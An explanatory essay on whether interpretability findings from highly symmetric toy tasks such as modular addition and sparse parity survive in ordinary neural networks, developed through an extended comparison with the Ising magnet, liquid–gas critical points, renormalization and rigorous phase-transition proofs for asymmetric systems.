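# Do findings from highly symmetric toy models hold in ordinary neural networks?

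## Symmetric tasks and what it would mean for a finding to survive

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's answers fit a set of examples. People design the training procedure but not the method of calculation it produces, and the finished weights are very hard to read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that method. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, in the hope of understanding and controlling the network better. Its basic units are features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network's internal activity represents, such as a curved line in an image. A circuit is a group of closely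 linked features and the weights that connect them.

Large language models have billions of weights and handle many tasks at once. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) argues that this mixture of tasks may make their circuits more complicated than any single task requires. Researchers therefore often begin with toy models, which are tasks or networks simple enough to analyse fully. Exact mathematical tasks are popular because, as *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) notes, they let researchers compare a network's success with the computation behind it. Researchers can write down the rule for adding two numbers, for example, but not the rule for telling dogs from cats in a photograph.

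Many of these exact tasks are also highly symmetric, unlike ordinary tasks such as predicting the next word of a text. It is therefore an open question whether findings from symmetric toy models hold in ordinary networks.

### Modular addition and sparse parity

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock, where p = 12, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the unseen pairs. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen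 pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is an example of grokking. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) recounts that researchers first noticed grokking in 2021, in tiny models trained on toy tasks.

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It does so at several frequencies k, each with its own angular step w = 2πk/113. The score for a candidate answer c is built from terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), each of which is largest when c is correct.

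Sparse parity is the task of reporting whether a few hidden bits out of many contain an odd number of ones. Suppose the input has six bits and the hidden bits are the first, third and fourth. For 101100 the answer is "odd", because all three hidden bits are ones. For 100111 the answer is "even", because only two of them are. The network has to learn which bits count from inputs paired with their answers. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) writes the bits as +1 and −1, which makes the answer the product of the hidden bits. The task is hard because knowing only some of the hidden bits doesn't help. A guess based on all but one of them is right exactly half the time, no better than chance.

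### Where the symmetry sits

A symmetry of a task is a change to the inputs that leaves the answer the same or changes it in a fixed, known way. In modular addition, raising one of the numbers by 1 always raises the answer by 1, wrapping around to 0 after the largest value, and raising one number while lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the answer. In sparse parity, where only a few hidden bits determine the answer, flipping one of those bits always reverses it, and flipping any other bit has no effect.

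These are symmetries of the target rule, but the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each input occurs, can also have symmetries. Barak and colleagues make every string of bits equally likely, so flipping or reordering the bits leaves the distribution unchanged. They chose this distribution to make the benchmark hard, since earlier work had shown that networks can learn parities efficiently under some more favourable distributions. If ones became more common than zeros, the input distribution would no longer be symmetric under flips, though the parity rule still would be.

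Symmetry can also be a property of the network and its training method together. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) defines this precisely. Let A(D) be the function that training produces from a data distribution D, and let g be a change to the inputs, such as a rotation. Training is equivariant under g if A(D) has the same probability distribution as A(g(D)) ∘ g. In other words, applying g to every training and test input leaves the distribution of the trained network's outputs unchanged. Whether this holds depends on the optimizer, the architecture and the random starting weights. It holds for all rotations when a standard fully connected network starts from Gaussian weights and is trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of making small corrections to the weights based on random samples of the data. Training can be symmetric in this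 sense even though the network's own output changes when its input is rotated.

One of their theorems shows why the location matters. It concerns a rule that adds many inputs of +1 or −1 and keeps the remainder after division by 8. If a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe, a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights cannot learn this rule from noisy examples in a reasonable time. The proof relies on the symmetry of the training. A method that could learn the rule could learn it equally well with an unknown set of signs reversed, and that problem is known to be hard under the same assumption. But an architecture that already computed the rule before training would have no difficulty. The finding therefore no longer holds when the network changes, even if the rule and the inputs stay the same.

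Weights have symmetries too. IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and fundamental physics, gives the example of swapping two neurons in a layer, which does not change the function the network computes. Both toy and ordinary networks have this symmetry, and many ordinary networks also have equivariant training. However, ordinary tasks mostly lack exact symmetry in the rule and in the inputs.

A task is generic if it has no exact symmetry or other special structure. Changing a few random entries in the addition table for p = 113 would make it generic, because no shift of the numbers would then map the table exactly onto itself. A completely random table would also be generic, but a network could only memorise it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem that no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary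 data. They also list regularities in images, sound and text, such as power-law word frequencies and patterns that repeat at several scales. These regularities are approximate and statistical, so natural data falls somewhere between the perfect addition table and the random one. A fair test of a toy finding would therefore remove the exact symmetry while leaving some structure to learn.

### Phase transitions and two kinds of universality

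A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's large-scale behaviour as a condition varies smoothly. When an iron magnet is slowly heated, it weakens and then, at a definite temperature, loses all its magnetism. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the two phases. For the magnet, this is the magnetisation, which is zero above the transition temperature and nonzero below it.

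Researchers who study neural networks use the term "phase transition" more loosely. The condition they vary is often training time, and they use test error as the order parameter. In physics a transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and a real training curve is at best very steep. Barak and colleagues did prove that, as the problem grows, one idealised network spends almost all of its training time before success with an error of at least 49%, where guessing would give 50%. The choice of order parameter also affects how abrupt the change looks. In the modular addition networks, Nanda and colleagues found other measures that improved gradually while test accuracy was still low.

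"Universality" means different things in physics and in interpretability. In physics, it means that systems that differ in their details share the same large-scale behaviour. The 2026 forum post *thoughts on learning mechanics* gives the classic example of magnets and water, which behave alike close to their critical points. Liquid and gas correspond to atomic magnets that point up and down. Magnets and water also have the same critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities vanish or diverge near the transition, although a water molecule has little in common with an iron atom.

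In interpretability, universality is the hypothesis that different models learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) separate a strong form, in which the same features and circuits appear in all models trained in similar ways, from a weak form, in which models share common principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. Their experiments on small networks favoured the weak form. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey and reach a similar conclusion. They find support for recurring algorithms and computational patterns, but less for convergence of internal representations, partly because the usual measures of similarity have proved fragile.

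Either kind of universality can hold without the other. Barak and colleagues trained very different networks on sparse parity, including ordinary two-layer networks, transformers and a single neuron with a sine-wave response. Almost all showed a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in error. The exceptions were two wide networks with polynomial responses, whose error fell steadily from the start. A single sine neuron is too small to contain a transformer's circuit, so these systems share their large-scale behaviour without sharing circuits. They may still learn in similar ways, since Barak and colleagues trace the hidden progress during the plateau to a signal in the training gradient that favours the correct bits. Similarity in how networks learn does not imply similarity in how they compute once trained, or the reverse.

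Modular addition is the opposite case. Nanda and colleagues report broadly the same circular algorithm in networks trained on different fractions of the data, but only some of these networks grok. With enough data, the delay disappears, and the errors on training and test pairs fall together.

### Three levels of survival

A finding survives if it still holds once the symmetry is gone. Because behaviour and circuits can come apart, it is necessary to specify what has survived:

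- **The phenomenon:** the same thing still happens. A network on a generic task might still generalise long after it has fitted its training data.
- **The mechanism:** the same internal process still produces it. The network might still place its inputs on circles and combine angles.
- **The numbers:** the same quantities still describe it, such as a critical exponent or the rate at which training time grows with the number of hidden bits.

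A finding that survives at one of these levels need not survive at the others. Magnets and water, for example, share numbers but not a microscopic mechanism. A finding must also be stable in the symmetric setting before we can meaningfully test whether it survives elsewhere. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, while another with the same design but a different random start used 2, 9, 19 and 31. Looking for those particular frequencies in a language model would be pointless, but it is reasonable to look for the circular method.

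*When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (Liu, 2026) cites the common criticism that a toy result may hold in a real model "for entirely different reasons". Liu describes one project that had this problem. A diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, behaved unexpectedly on small photographs. A student reproduced the behaviour with a simple network and two-dimensional points, but it was unclear whether the cause was the same, and the measurement designed for the toy version did not carry over to the diffusion model.

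Liu sorts AI research by whether the data and the network are simple or complex, and counts everything outside Zone 4, where both are complex, as a toy model.

| | Simple network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple data** | Zone 1: much of machine-learning theory | Zone 2: controlled tasks paired with real language models |
| **Complex data** | Zone 3: simple models that account for complex observations, as in traditional science | Zone 4: mainstream modern AI |

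Small networks that learn modular addition or sparse parity belong in Zone 1. The grid doesn't treat symmetry separately from simplicity, but simple data can lack symmetry, as a random scatter of points in the plane does. Going from Zone 1 to Zone 4 usually changes the size of the network, the variety of the data and the symmetry of the task together. If a finding doesn't hold in Zone 4, the loss of symmetry is therefore only one possible cause. Liu advises changing one feature at a time.

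### Why the answer matters

The answer affects where interpretability researchers should spend their effort. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, insights from small models will transfer to the models people use in practice. If it fails, small models may still teach some general principles, but the field should turn to automated methods that work directly on large models. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers little hope of finding common patterns across networks and datasets if hypotheses of this kind are false. But even strong universality among networks that add would not establish that findings transfer to language models, because the hypothesis concerns models trained on similar tasks, and modular addition is not obviously similar to predicting text. Nanda and colleagues were also cautious about transfer, noting that larger models use larger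 and more numerous circuits and that their own progress measures were specific to small networks on one task.

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and two of their five lines of evidence are that solvable settings exist and that universal phenomena appear across architectures and datasets. They compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom and the Ising model of a magnet, simple cases that gave physicists intuition about a much wider class of systems. But they consider it an open problem in what sense large models trained differently learn similar representations, and say that a precise answer would give confidence that theory developed in one setting transfers to others. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. Modular arithmetic, one of their solvable examples,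 is both small and handcrafted, so it could be one of the exceptions.

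## The liquid–gas transition and the Ising magnet

Simon and colleagues offer the Ising model of a magnet as a precedent for solvable neural networks. The model has an exact symmetry between its two magnetic phases. A boiling liquid has no such symmetry, since no simple operation turns an arrangement of molecules in water into an equally likely arrangement in steam. Even so, physicists found the first signs in measurements that the two transitions share critical exponents, and then explained the match with a theory of large-scale behaviour. Mathematical proofs came later and still cover only some simplified fluids.

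### The Ising model and Peierls' argument

The physicist Ernst Ising studied the model in the 1920s with his adviser Wilhelm Lenz. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, describes it as a shortcut that captures the main qualitative features of a magnet. Each site of a regular lattice has a spin s, which is +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy of an arrangement of spins is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ

The first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and the second over all sites. J is positive, so aligned neighbours lower the energy. h is an external magnetic field that favours one direction. At temperature T, measured in units of energy, each arrangement has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Low temperatures therefore favour aligned spins.

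When h = 0, reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, because both factors in each product sᵢsⱼ change sign. Because of this spin-flip symmetry, any transition between a mostly-up phase and a mostly-down phase must occur at h = 0.

It isn't obvious that the model has such a transition, and a one-dimensional chain of spins has none. In 1936 Rudolf Peierls argued that the two-dimensional model does have one at low temperature, and Roland Dobrushin and Robert Griffiths made the argument fully rigorous in the 1960s. It runs as follows:

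1. Take a large square of spins with h = 0 and hold the spins along its edge up. The aim is to show that the central spin is probably up too, however far away the edge is.
2. Suppose the central spin is down. Draw a line between each pair of neighbours that disagree. The lines form closed loops, called contours, and at least one of them surrounds the centre. Let its length be L.
3. Reverse every spin inside this loop. Two neighbours inside the loop both change sign, so their energy stays the same. Only the L pairs on either side of the loop go from disagreeing to agreeing, which lowers the energy by 2JL.
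4. Every arrangement that contains the loop therefore has a partner without it that is exp(2JL/T) times as likely. The probability of this particular loop is at most exp(−2JL/T).
5. Count the possible loops. A loop of length L around the centre must cross the row to the right of the centre at one of at most L/2 places, and each further step can go in at most three directions. There are at most (L/2) × 3^(L−1) such loops.
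6. Multiply this count by the probability and add up the results for L = 4, 6, 8 and so on. The total is below one half whenever T is less than about 1.38J, whatever the size of the square. The central spin is then up more often than down.
7. Now hold the edge down. By symmetry, the central spin is down more often than up. The same model at the same temperature and field therefore has two phases.

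The temperature bound is crude, since the true critical temperature is about 2.27J. The proof's reliance on the spin flip in steps 3 and 7 matters more here. Friedli and Velenik (2017), in *Pirogov–Sinai Theory*, call this symmetry "a crucial simplifying feature". If up and down were not equivalent, reversing the spins inside a loop could raise the energy by an amount proportional to the enclosed area. For a large loop, this increase could exceed the energy reduction along the boundary. A proof for one phase would also no longer automatically give a proof for the other.

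### Reading the magnet as a fluid

Physicists can turn the magnet into a simple fluid by relabelling it. In this lattice gas, a site with spin up contains a molecule and a site with spin down is empty. Let n be 1 for a full site and 0 for an empty one, so that n = (1 + s)/2. If neighbouring molecules attract with energy ε and a chemical potential μ controls how readily molecules enter the system, the energy is −ε Σ nᵢnⱼ − μ Σ nᵢ. On a square lattice, substituting for n gives the Ising energy plus a constant, with J = ε/4 and h = μ/2 + ε. The mostly full phase is the liquid and the mostly empty phase is the vapour.

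Flipping the spins corresponds to swapping molecules and gaps, which is known as particle–hole symmetry. Because of this symmetry, the densities of the coexisting liquid and vapour are equally far above and below half-filling at every temperature, so their average never changes.

Real molecules repel each other at close range and attract each other farther apart, while the gaps between them do neither. Kadanoff therefore calls the symmetry between liquid and gas only approximate, whereas the corresponding symmetry in most magnets is essentially exact. The lattice gas shows that a symmetric fluid would behave like the Ising model, but measurements were needed to find out whether ordinary fluids do too.

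### Measurements, exact results and computed exponents

In 1869 Thomas Andrews found that the difference in density between liquid and gaseous carbon dioxide shrinks as the temperature rises and vanishes at a critical point. Close to the critical temperature Tc, the difference follows a power law:

ρ(liquid) − ρ(gas) ∝ (Tc − T)^β

The power β is a critical exponent. The same exponent describes how a magnet's magnetisation vanishes. Bringing a fluid eight times closer to Tc halves the density difference if β is 1/3, and cuts it by a factor of 2.8 if β is 1/2.

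Johannes van der Waals proposed the first theory of this transition in 1873. His equation for the pressure of N molecules in a volume V is p = NT/(V − Nb) − a(N/V)², where b accounts for the space each molecule takes up and a for the attraction between molecules. It is a mean-field theory, in which each molecule responds to the average effect of the others. Mean-field theories of magnets followed, and they all gave β = 1/2. Andrews' data fitted a value much closer to 1/3, but for decades no rival theory gave a value other than 1/2.

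In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim compared many fluids at once. As *Gas-Liquid Phase Transition in Statistical Mechanics* recounts, he collected the densities of coexisting liquid and vapour for eight substances. They were neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane. He divided each density and temperature by its value at the critical point, and the data then fell close to a single curve. The University of Rhode Island's *Law of corresponding states* gives the two formulas that describe it, with densities and temperatures in these reduced units:

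- difference between the liquid and vapour densities ≈ (7/2)(1 − T)^(1/3)
- average of the liquid and vapour densities ≈ 1 + (3/4)(1 − T)

At 10% below the critical temperature, the liquid has about 1.89 times the critical density and the vapour about 0.26 times. Their average is 1.075, whereas particle–hole symmetry would keep it at exactly 1. Guggenheim's data gave an exponent near 1/3 even though the fluids were measurably asymmetric.

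The year before, Lars Onsager had published an exact solution of the two-dimensional Ising model without a field. C. N. Yang later calculated its magnetisation and found β = 1/8. This proved that a model with simple local forces could have an exponent other than 1/2, although it didn't explain the value for three-dimensional fluids. Cyril Domb's group at King's College London then estimated exponents in three dimensions from long series expansions. Kadanoff reports that their values for several lattices roughly agreed with experiments on liquids and magnetic materials and differed substantially from mean-field theory.

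Other measurements supported the same conclusion. Alexander Voronel' and his group found that the heat capacity of a fluid appears to grow without limit at the critical point, whereas mean-field theory predicts a finite jump. Surface tension allows a more exact comparison. In the 1960s Benjamin Widom argued that it vanishes with an exponent of 2ν, where ν describes how the correlation length grows, and the correlation length is the distance over which fluctuations in one place affect another. Experiments on fluids gave 1.22 to 1.27 for the surface-tension exponent. The three-dimensional Ising value of ν is 0.630, which gives 1.26, while van der Waals' theory gives 1.5.

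That value comes from the conformal bootstrap, which narrows down the exponents using consistency conditions on systems that look the same at every scale. *3D Ising Model* (2020) lists bootstrap results that imply β = 0.3264. Computer simulations in *Ising models on the hydrogen peroxide and other lattices* (2026) imply 0.3266. The difference is larger than the quoted errors but far too small to affect the comparison with fluids.

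| Setting | β |
|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 |
| Ising model, two dimensions | 1/8 (exact) |
| Ising model, three dimensions | about 0.326 |
| Guggenheim's fit to eight fluids | about 1/3 |

Guggenheim's fit could not have reliably distinguished an exponent of 1/3 from one of 0.326. Over a hundredfold change in the distance from Tc, switching between the two exponents changes the predicted density difference by only about 3%. The evidence for a shared set of exponents is stronger than this fit alone because it also includes heat capacity, surface tension and measurements on magnets.

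### Removing the asymmetric term

In 1937 Lev Landau wrote the mean-field theories in a common form that shows why the transition can survive without the symmetry. Near the critical point, the free energy F is a short power series in the order parameter m, and the system settles at the value of m that makes F smallest. For a fluid, m is the density measured from some reference value. Up to the fourth power,

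F = −hm + rm² + cm³ + um⁴

where u is positive, r falls as the temperature falls, and h acts as a field. In a fluid, the chemical potential or the pressure controls h.

In the magnet, reversing both m and h must leave F unchanged, so c = 0. With h = 0, F then has a single minimum at m = 0 when r is positive and two equal minima at m = ±√(−r/2u) when r is negative. The critical point is at r = 0 and h = 0. The square root gives the mean-field exponent 1/2.

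A fluid has no symmetry that rules out the cubic term. But measuring the density from a different reference point removes it. Substituting m = φ − c/(4u) gives, apart from a constant,

F = −Hφ + Rφ² + uφ⁴

with R = r − 3c²/(8u) and H = h + cr/(2u) − c³/(8u²)

This has exactly the form of the magnet's free energy, with R and H in place of r and h. The critical point is at R = 0 and H = 0.

If u = 1 and c = 0.4, the shift is 0.1, R is r − 0.06, and H is h + 0.2r − 0.008. The critical point, where R and H are both zero, moves from r = 0, h = 0 to r = 0.06, h = −0.004. Below r = 0.06, two phases coexist wherever H = 0. At r = 0.04, for instance, this requires h = 0, and the two phases have φ = ±0.1, or m = 0 and m = −0.2. The original formula gives the same two phases, because 0.04m² + 0.4m³ + m⁴ equals m²(m + 0.2)², which is zero at both values of m and positive everywhere else.

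The transition and its exponent survive in the fluid, but the critical point is harder to reach. Symmetry fixes h at zero in the magnet, so an experimenter has to tune only the temperature. The fluid requires tuning two variables. Someone who could vary r but had to keep h at 0 would miss the critical point and see the density jump at r = 0.04. In an ordinary fluid, an experimenter can reach the critical point by adjusting both temperature and pressure.

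The calculation doesn't depend on the mean-field value of the exponent. When m varies from place to place, Landau's theory adds a term for its gradient, which doesn't change when m is shifted by a constant. The symmetric and asymmetric versions therefore remain equivalent with fluctuations included, provided that the free energy has no terms above the fourth power of m. A real fluid also has fifth-power and higher terms, which this shift can't completely remove. To find out whether they matter, physicists needed a way to track how each term changes from small scales to large ones.

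### Why most details fade at large scales

Mean-field theory fails near the critical point because it leaves out fluctuations. As a fluid approaches this point, patches of higher and lower density appear at every size up to the correlation length, which grows without limit. In Ising-type systems, these fluctuations dominate in up to four dimensions.

In the 1960s Kadanoff suggested describing such a system in successively larger blocks. His illustration divides 81 spins on a square lattice into nine blocks of nine. Each block becomes a single new spin that points the way most of its original spins do. The new lattice has three times the spacing, but near the critical point it should behave like another Ising model with different settings.

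The two settings that matter most are t, the distance from the critical temperature, and h, the field. When the spacing grows by a factor ℓ, t and h are each multiplied by a different power of ℓ. In three dimensions, the 2026 simulations give powers of 1.58693 for t and 2.48178 for h. Tripling the spacing therefore makes the model look almost 6 times farther from its critical temperature and makes its field look about 15 times stronger.

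These two powers also determine β. The same change of scale multiplies the magnetisation per spin by ℓ^(3 − 2.48178), or about ℓ^0.518. A model that begins very close to the critical temperature must be rescaled by about ℓ = t^(−1/1.587) before the rescaled t reaches 1, where its magnetisation has an ordinary size. The magnetisation at the original scale is smaller by a factor of ℓ^0.518, so it is proportional to t^(0.518/1.587), which gives β = 0.3266.

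Around 1970, Kenneth Wilson turned this picture into a method of calculation, the renormalization group. Kadanoff had followed only a few settings, but Wilson allowed every kind of interaction the system might contain and applied the change of scale repeatedly. At a critical point, the interactions settle at a fixed point, where further changes of scale do not change them.

Small departures from the fixed point fall into three groups. Relevant perturbations grow as the scale ℓ increases and drive the system away from criticality, so an experimenter must tune them to zero. Irrelevant perturbations shrink. Marginal ones, which are rare, do neither and can make the exponents vary continuously. In the three-dimensional Ising model, bootstrap calculations show that the slowest-shrinking of the usual irrelevant perturbations falls as ℓ^(−0.83). After the scale has tripled five times, only about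 1% of it is left, while a small error in the temperature has grown about 6,000-fold.

All systems that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class and share their critical exponents. Classes differ mainly in the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. For example, superfluids share a class with magnets whose spins can point anywhere in a plane, while ordinary fluids share another with the Ising model. The arrangement of the lattice doesn't affect the exponents, and the 2026 simulations confirmed this on many different three-dimensional lattices. However, all of the simulated models keep the spin-flip symmetry, so they don't test the effect of asymmetry.

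Some asymmetry matters at large scales. A field h breaks the spin-flip symmetry, and it grows faster than r, the other relevant perturbation. A fluid can still reach its critical point because the experimenter can cancel the effect of h by adjusting the pressure. The cubic term only shifts the values of r and h at which the critical point occurs, and the remaining asymmetry fades at large scales. The critical fluid therefore has a symmetry that its molecules lack. *Emergent Ising symmetry and supercritical fluids* (2025) derives such a symmetry near the critical point of van der Waals fluids, though only with mean-field exponents. A similar argument for neural networks would have to identify what grows when a task loses its symmetry, and what in the network or its training could cancel it.

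### What remains of the asymmetry in fluids

The asymmetry does affect the average density of the coexisting liquid and vapour, called the diameter of the coexistence curve. In the lattice gas this average is constant. In 1886 Louis Cailletet and Émile Mathias reported that in real fluids it changes linearly with temperature. Guggenheim's formula has a slope of 3/4. Anisimov and Wang's *The Nature of Asymmetry in Fluid Criticality* gives slopes ranging from 0.02 for helium-3 to more than 1 for other fluids.

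Theory predicts that the line bends near the critical point. Temperature and field are separate controls in the Ising model, but *Critical Point Field Mixing in an Asymmetric Lattice Gas Model* explains that in a fluid, where the phases are not symmetric, the quantities that play these two roles each mix temperature and chemical potential. This adds a term to the diameter that varies as t^(1−α), where α is the heat-capacity exponent, about 0.109. *Asymmetric Fluid Criticality I* adds pressure to the mixture and finds another term, which varies as t^(2β). Since 2β is about 0.65 and 1 − α is about 0.89, the pressure term is larger close enough to the critical point.

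These terms are hard to measure because they are small and vary similarly with temperature over a limited range. Anisimov and Wang separated them by combining density measurements with heat-capacity data, which left only two coefficients to fit. They used temperatures from 1% to 0.01% below Tc, stopping there because gravity and impurities can distort results any closer. In sulphur hexafluoride, the t^(2β) term dominated. In nitrogen, the two terms partly cancelled, so the diameter looked almost straight even near the critical point.

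The exponents of both terms come from the symmetric Ising model. An earlier renormalization-group calculation had given the fifth-power term a separate exponent of about 1.3. Anisimov and Wang argue that this additional exponent is unnecessary for fluids, because a more general redefinition of the order parameter, which mixes in entropy as well as density, removes the fifth-power term. Their fits support this, but the evidence is more delicate than the evidence for β. In either case, the asymmetry becomes less important near the critical point. Relative to the difference between the two densities, the t^(2β) term shrinks as t^β, or by a factor of about 4.5 between 1% and 0.01% below Tc. This decline is slow enough that a researcher who measures too far from the critical point could mistake the remaining asymmetry for a failure of universality.

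### Proofs for systems without symmetry

The renormalization group explains why fluids and magnets share exponents, but physicists usually apply it with approximations. Proving rigorously that the transition exists is a separate problem. Peierls' argument can't be applied directly when up and down are not equivalent. Sergey Pirogov and Yakov Sinai developed a theory for such cases in papers published in 1975 and 1976.

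Friedli and Velenik illustrate it with a small change to the Ising model. They add ε Σ sᵢsⱼsₖ to the energy, summed over groups of three nearby spins, with ε small. Reversing every spin changes the sign of this term, so the model loses its symmetry at h = 0. On a square lattice, which has four such groups per site, the zero-temperature transition moves to h = 4ε, where the all-up and all-down arrangements have the same energy.

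At higher temperatures each phase contains small droplets of the other, and these droplets change the two phases' free energies by different amounts. The transition occurs where the two free energies are equal. Locating this point requires adding up the effects of the droplets, which is circular because the sum is under control only if large droplets are rare, and away from the transition large droplets of the favoured phase are not rare. Their volume lowers the free energy by more than their surface raises it.

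The theory avoids the problem by first assigning each phase a provisional free energy, excluding any droplets that would grow without limit. Mathematicians then prove, working from small droplets to large ones, that the phase with the lowest provisional free energy has no such droplets, so its provisional value is its true free energy. Finally, they adjust h until the two phases' provisional values are equal. For the modified Ising model, this gives a single transition point for each small ε at low enough temperature, with two distinct phases at that point.

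The theory works in two or more dimensions and makes two main assumptions. The system must have a finite number of repeating lowest-energy arrangements, and the energy of a boundary between them must grow at least in proportion to the boundary's size. According to Kotecký's *Pirogov-Sinai Theory*, the phase diagram at low temperature is then only a small perturbation of the one at zero temperature. The theory also covers models with more than two phases. Friedli and Velenik use it to construct the phase diagram of a model whose spins can be +1, 0 or −1, although no symmetry relates the 0 phase to the other two.

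This is strong evidence that the existence of a transition doesn't depend on symmetry, but it isn't evidence about the critical exponents. As Friedli and Velenik explain, the method gives precise results only near a regime that is already well understood, which for these models is zero temperature. The critical point is far outside that range.

Molecules that move freely in space are harder to analyze than spins on a lattice, because even their lowest-energy arrangements are difficult to describe. In 1971 David Ruelle proved that a model with two kinds of particle has a transition, but his proof relied heavily on the symmetry between the two kinds. Lebowitz, Mazel and Presutti gave the first proof for a single kind of particle, with forces of finite range and no symmetry, in *Rigorous Proof of a Liquid-Vapor Phase Transition in a Continuum Particle System*. They announced it in 1998 and published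 it in full in 1999.

Their particles attract in pairs and repel in groups of four, and both forces have a long range, 1/γ. As γ approaches zero, mean-field theory becomes exact. For a density ρ, inverse temperature β (not the exponent) and chemical potential λ, the free energy is then

f(ρ) = ρ(log ρ − 1)/β − λρ − ρ²/2 + ρ⁴/24

When β is above (3/2)^(3/2), about 1.84, and λ has the right value, this function has two equal minima, one for the vapour and one for the liquid. The theorem is that both phases persist when the range is finite but long enough, for a band of temperatures below the mean-field critical point.

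To prove it, Lebowitz and colleagues divided space into cubes much larger than the distance between particles but much smaller than the range of the forces. The density in each cube then acts like a spin on a lattice. Because each cube contains many particles, the effective temperature of this lattice is very low, and Pirogov–Sinai theory applies at low temperatures. Earlier work had used a version of Peierls' argument and spin-flip symmetry to reach a similar result for Ising models with long-range forces. Lebowitz and colleagues needed the full Pirogov–Sinai theory because their system lacks that symmetry.

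The four-body repulsion prevents the particles from collapsing together, but it isn't a realistic force. *Liquid-Gas phase transition for Gibbs point process with Quermass interaction* (Dereudre and Renaud Chan, 2023) adapts Pirogov–Sinai theory to another continuum model, whose energy depends on the volume, surface and topology of a union of balls centred on the particles. *Liquid-vapor transition in a model of a continuum particle system* (He, Jauslin and colleagues, 2025) proves the transition for a model with forces only between pairs of particles. The model divides space into cubes and makes the long-range attraction constant within a cube and between adjacent cubes. The short-range forces can be realistic but act only between particles in the same cube. The proof doesn't assume any symmetry between liquid and vapour, but it uses reflection positivity, a property that depends on the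 mirror symmetry of the grid of cubes. Computer simulations consistently show a liquid–vapour transition in standard models of molecular forces without such a grid, but He and colleagues report that a proof is still missing.

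## When breaking the symmetry changes or removes the transition

Fluids keep the Ising transition because an experimenter can cancel the field-like part of their asymmetry by adjusting the pressure, and the rest fades at large scales. Other ways of breaking a symmetry either remove the transition or keep it but change its critical exponents.

### A uniform field

If nothing cancels a steady upward field h, an Ising magnet has more spins up than down at every temperature, so its magnetisation never reaches zero. That alone doesn't rule out an abrupt change at some other combination of temperature and field. Lee and Yang (1952) ruled it out in *Statistical Theory of Equations of State and Phase Transitions* with a theorem about the roots of a polynomial.

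The sum of exp(−E/T) over all arrangements of the spins determines the free energy. For N spins, this sum is a simple factor times a polynomial of degree N in z = exp(−2h/T). For two spins the polynomial is

1 + 2xz + z², with x = exp(−2J/T)

The outer terms come from the two aligned arrangements and the middle term from the two mixed ones. All the coefficients are positive, so no root is a positive number. The free energy of a finite magnet therefore varies smoothly with the field. An infinite magnet can change abruptly only at a positive value of z that the roots approach as the magnet grows.

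When J is positive, x is below 1 and the two roots are −x ± i√(1 − x²), which lie on the circle of radius 1 in the complex plane. Lee and Yang proved that the roots lie on this circle for any number of spins, any range of interaction, any number of dimensions and any lattice, provided every interaction favours alignment. The circle meets the positive real axis only at z = 1, where h = 0, so any nonzero field removes the transition.

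A weak field still leaves behaviour that closely resembles a transition. In three dimensions, the rates at which t and h grow with scale imply that the field blurs the transition only within about h^0.64 of the critical temperature. If h is 0.0001J, that is roughly 0.3% of the critical temperature. In coarser measurements, the magnetisation would appear to vanish at a definite temperature.

### A random field

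The field can also vary from site to site, with independent random values that average zero and have a typical size Δ much smaller than J. No individual magnet of this kind has the spin-flip symmetry. However, *Theory of Random Magnets* (Fisher, Grinstein and Khurana, 1988) explains that the symmetry remains in a statistical sense, because reversed fields are as likely as the original ones.

In 1975 Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma estimated whether weak random fields destroy the order. Their argument starts with every spin up in d dimensions and reverses a droplet of width L:

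- **Cost.** Spins on either side of the droplet's surface now disagree, which costs an energy of about J × L^(d−1).
- **Gain.** The droplet contains about L^d fields, which mostly cancel and leave an excess of about L^(d/2) in one direction. Where the excess points down, reversing the droplet gains about Δ × L^(d/2).

The ratio of the energy released by reversing a droplet to the energy its wall adds is (Δ/J) × L^(1−d/2). When Δ = J/10, this ratio reaches 1 in one dimension at a width of about 100, so longer droplets reverse and break up the order. In three dimensions, reversing a droplet of that width releases about 100J, but its wall adds about 10,000J, and larger droplets are even less favourable. In two dimensions, both energies grow in proportion to L. Fisher and colleagues describe a refined argument for this case, in which the wall bends to take in pockets of downward fields, releasing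 enough extra energy to destroy the order.

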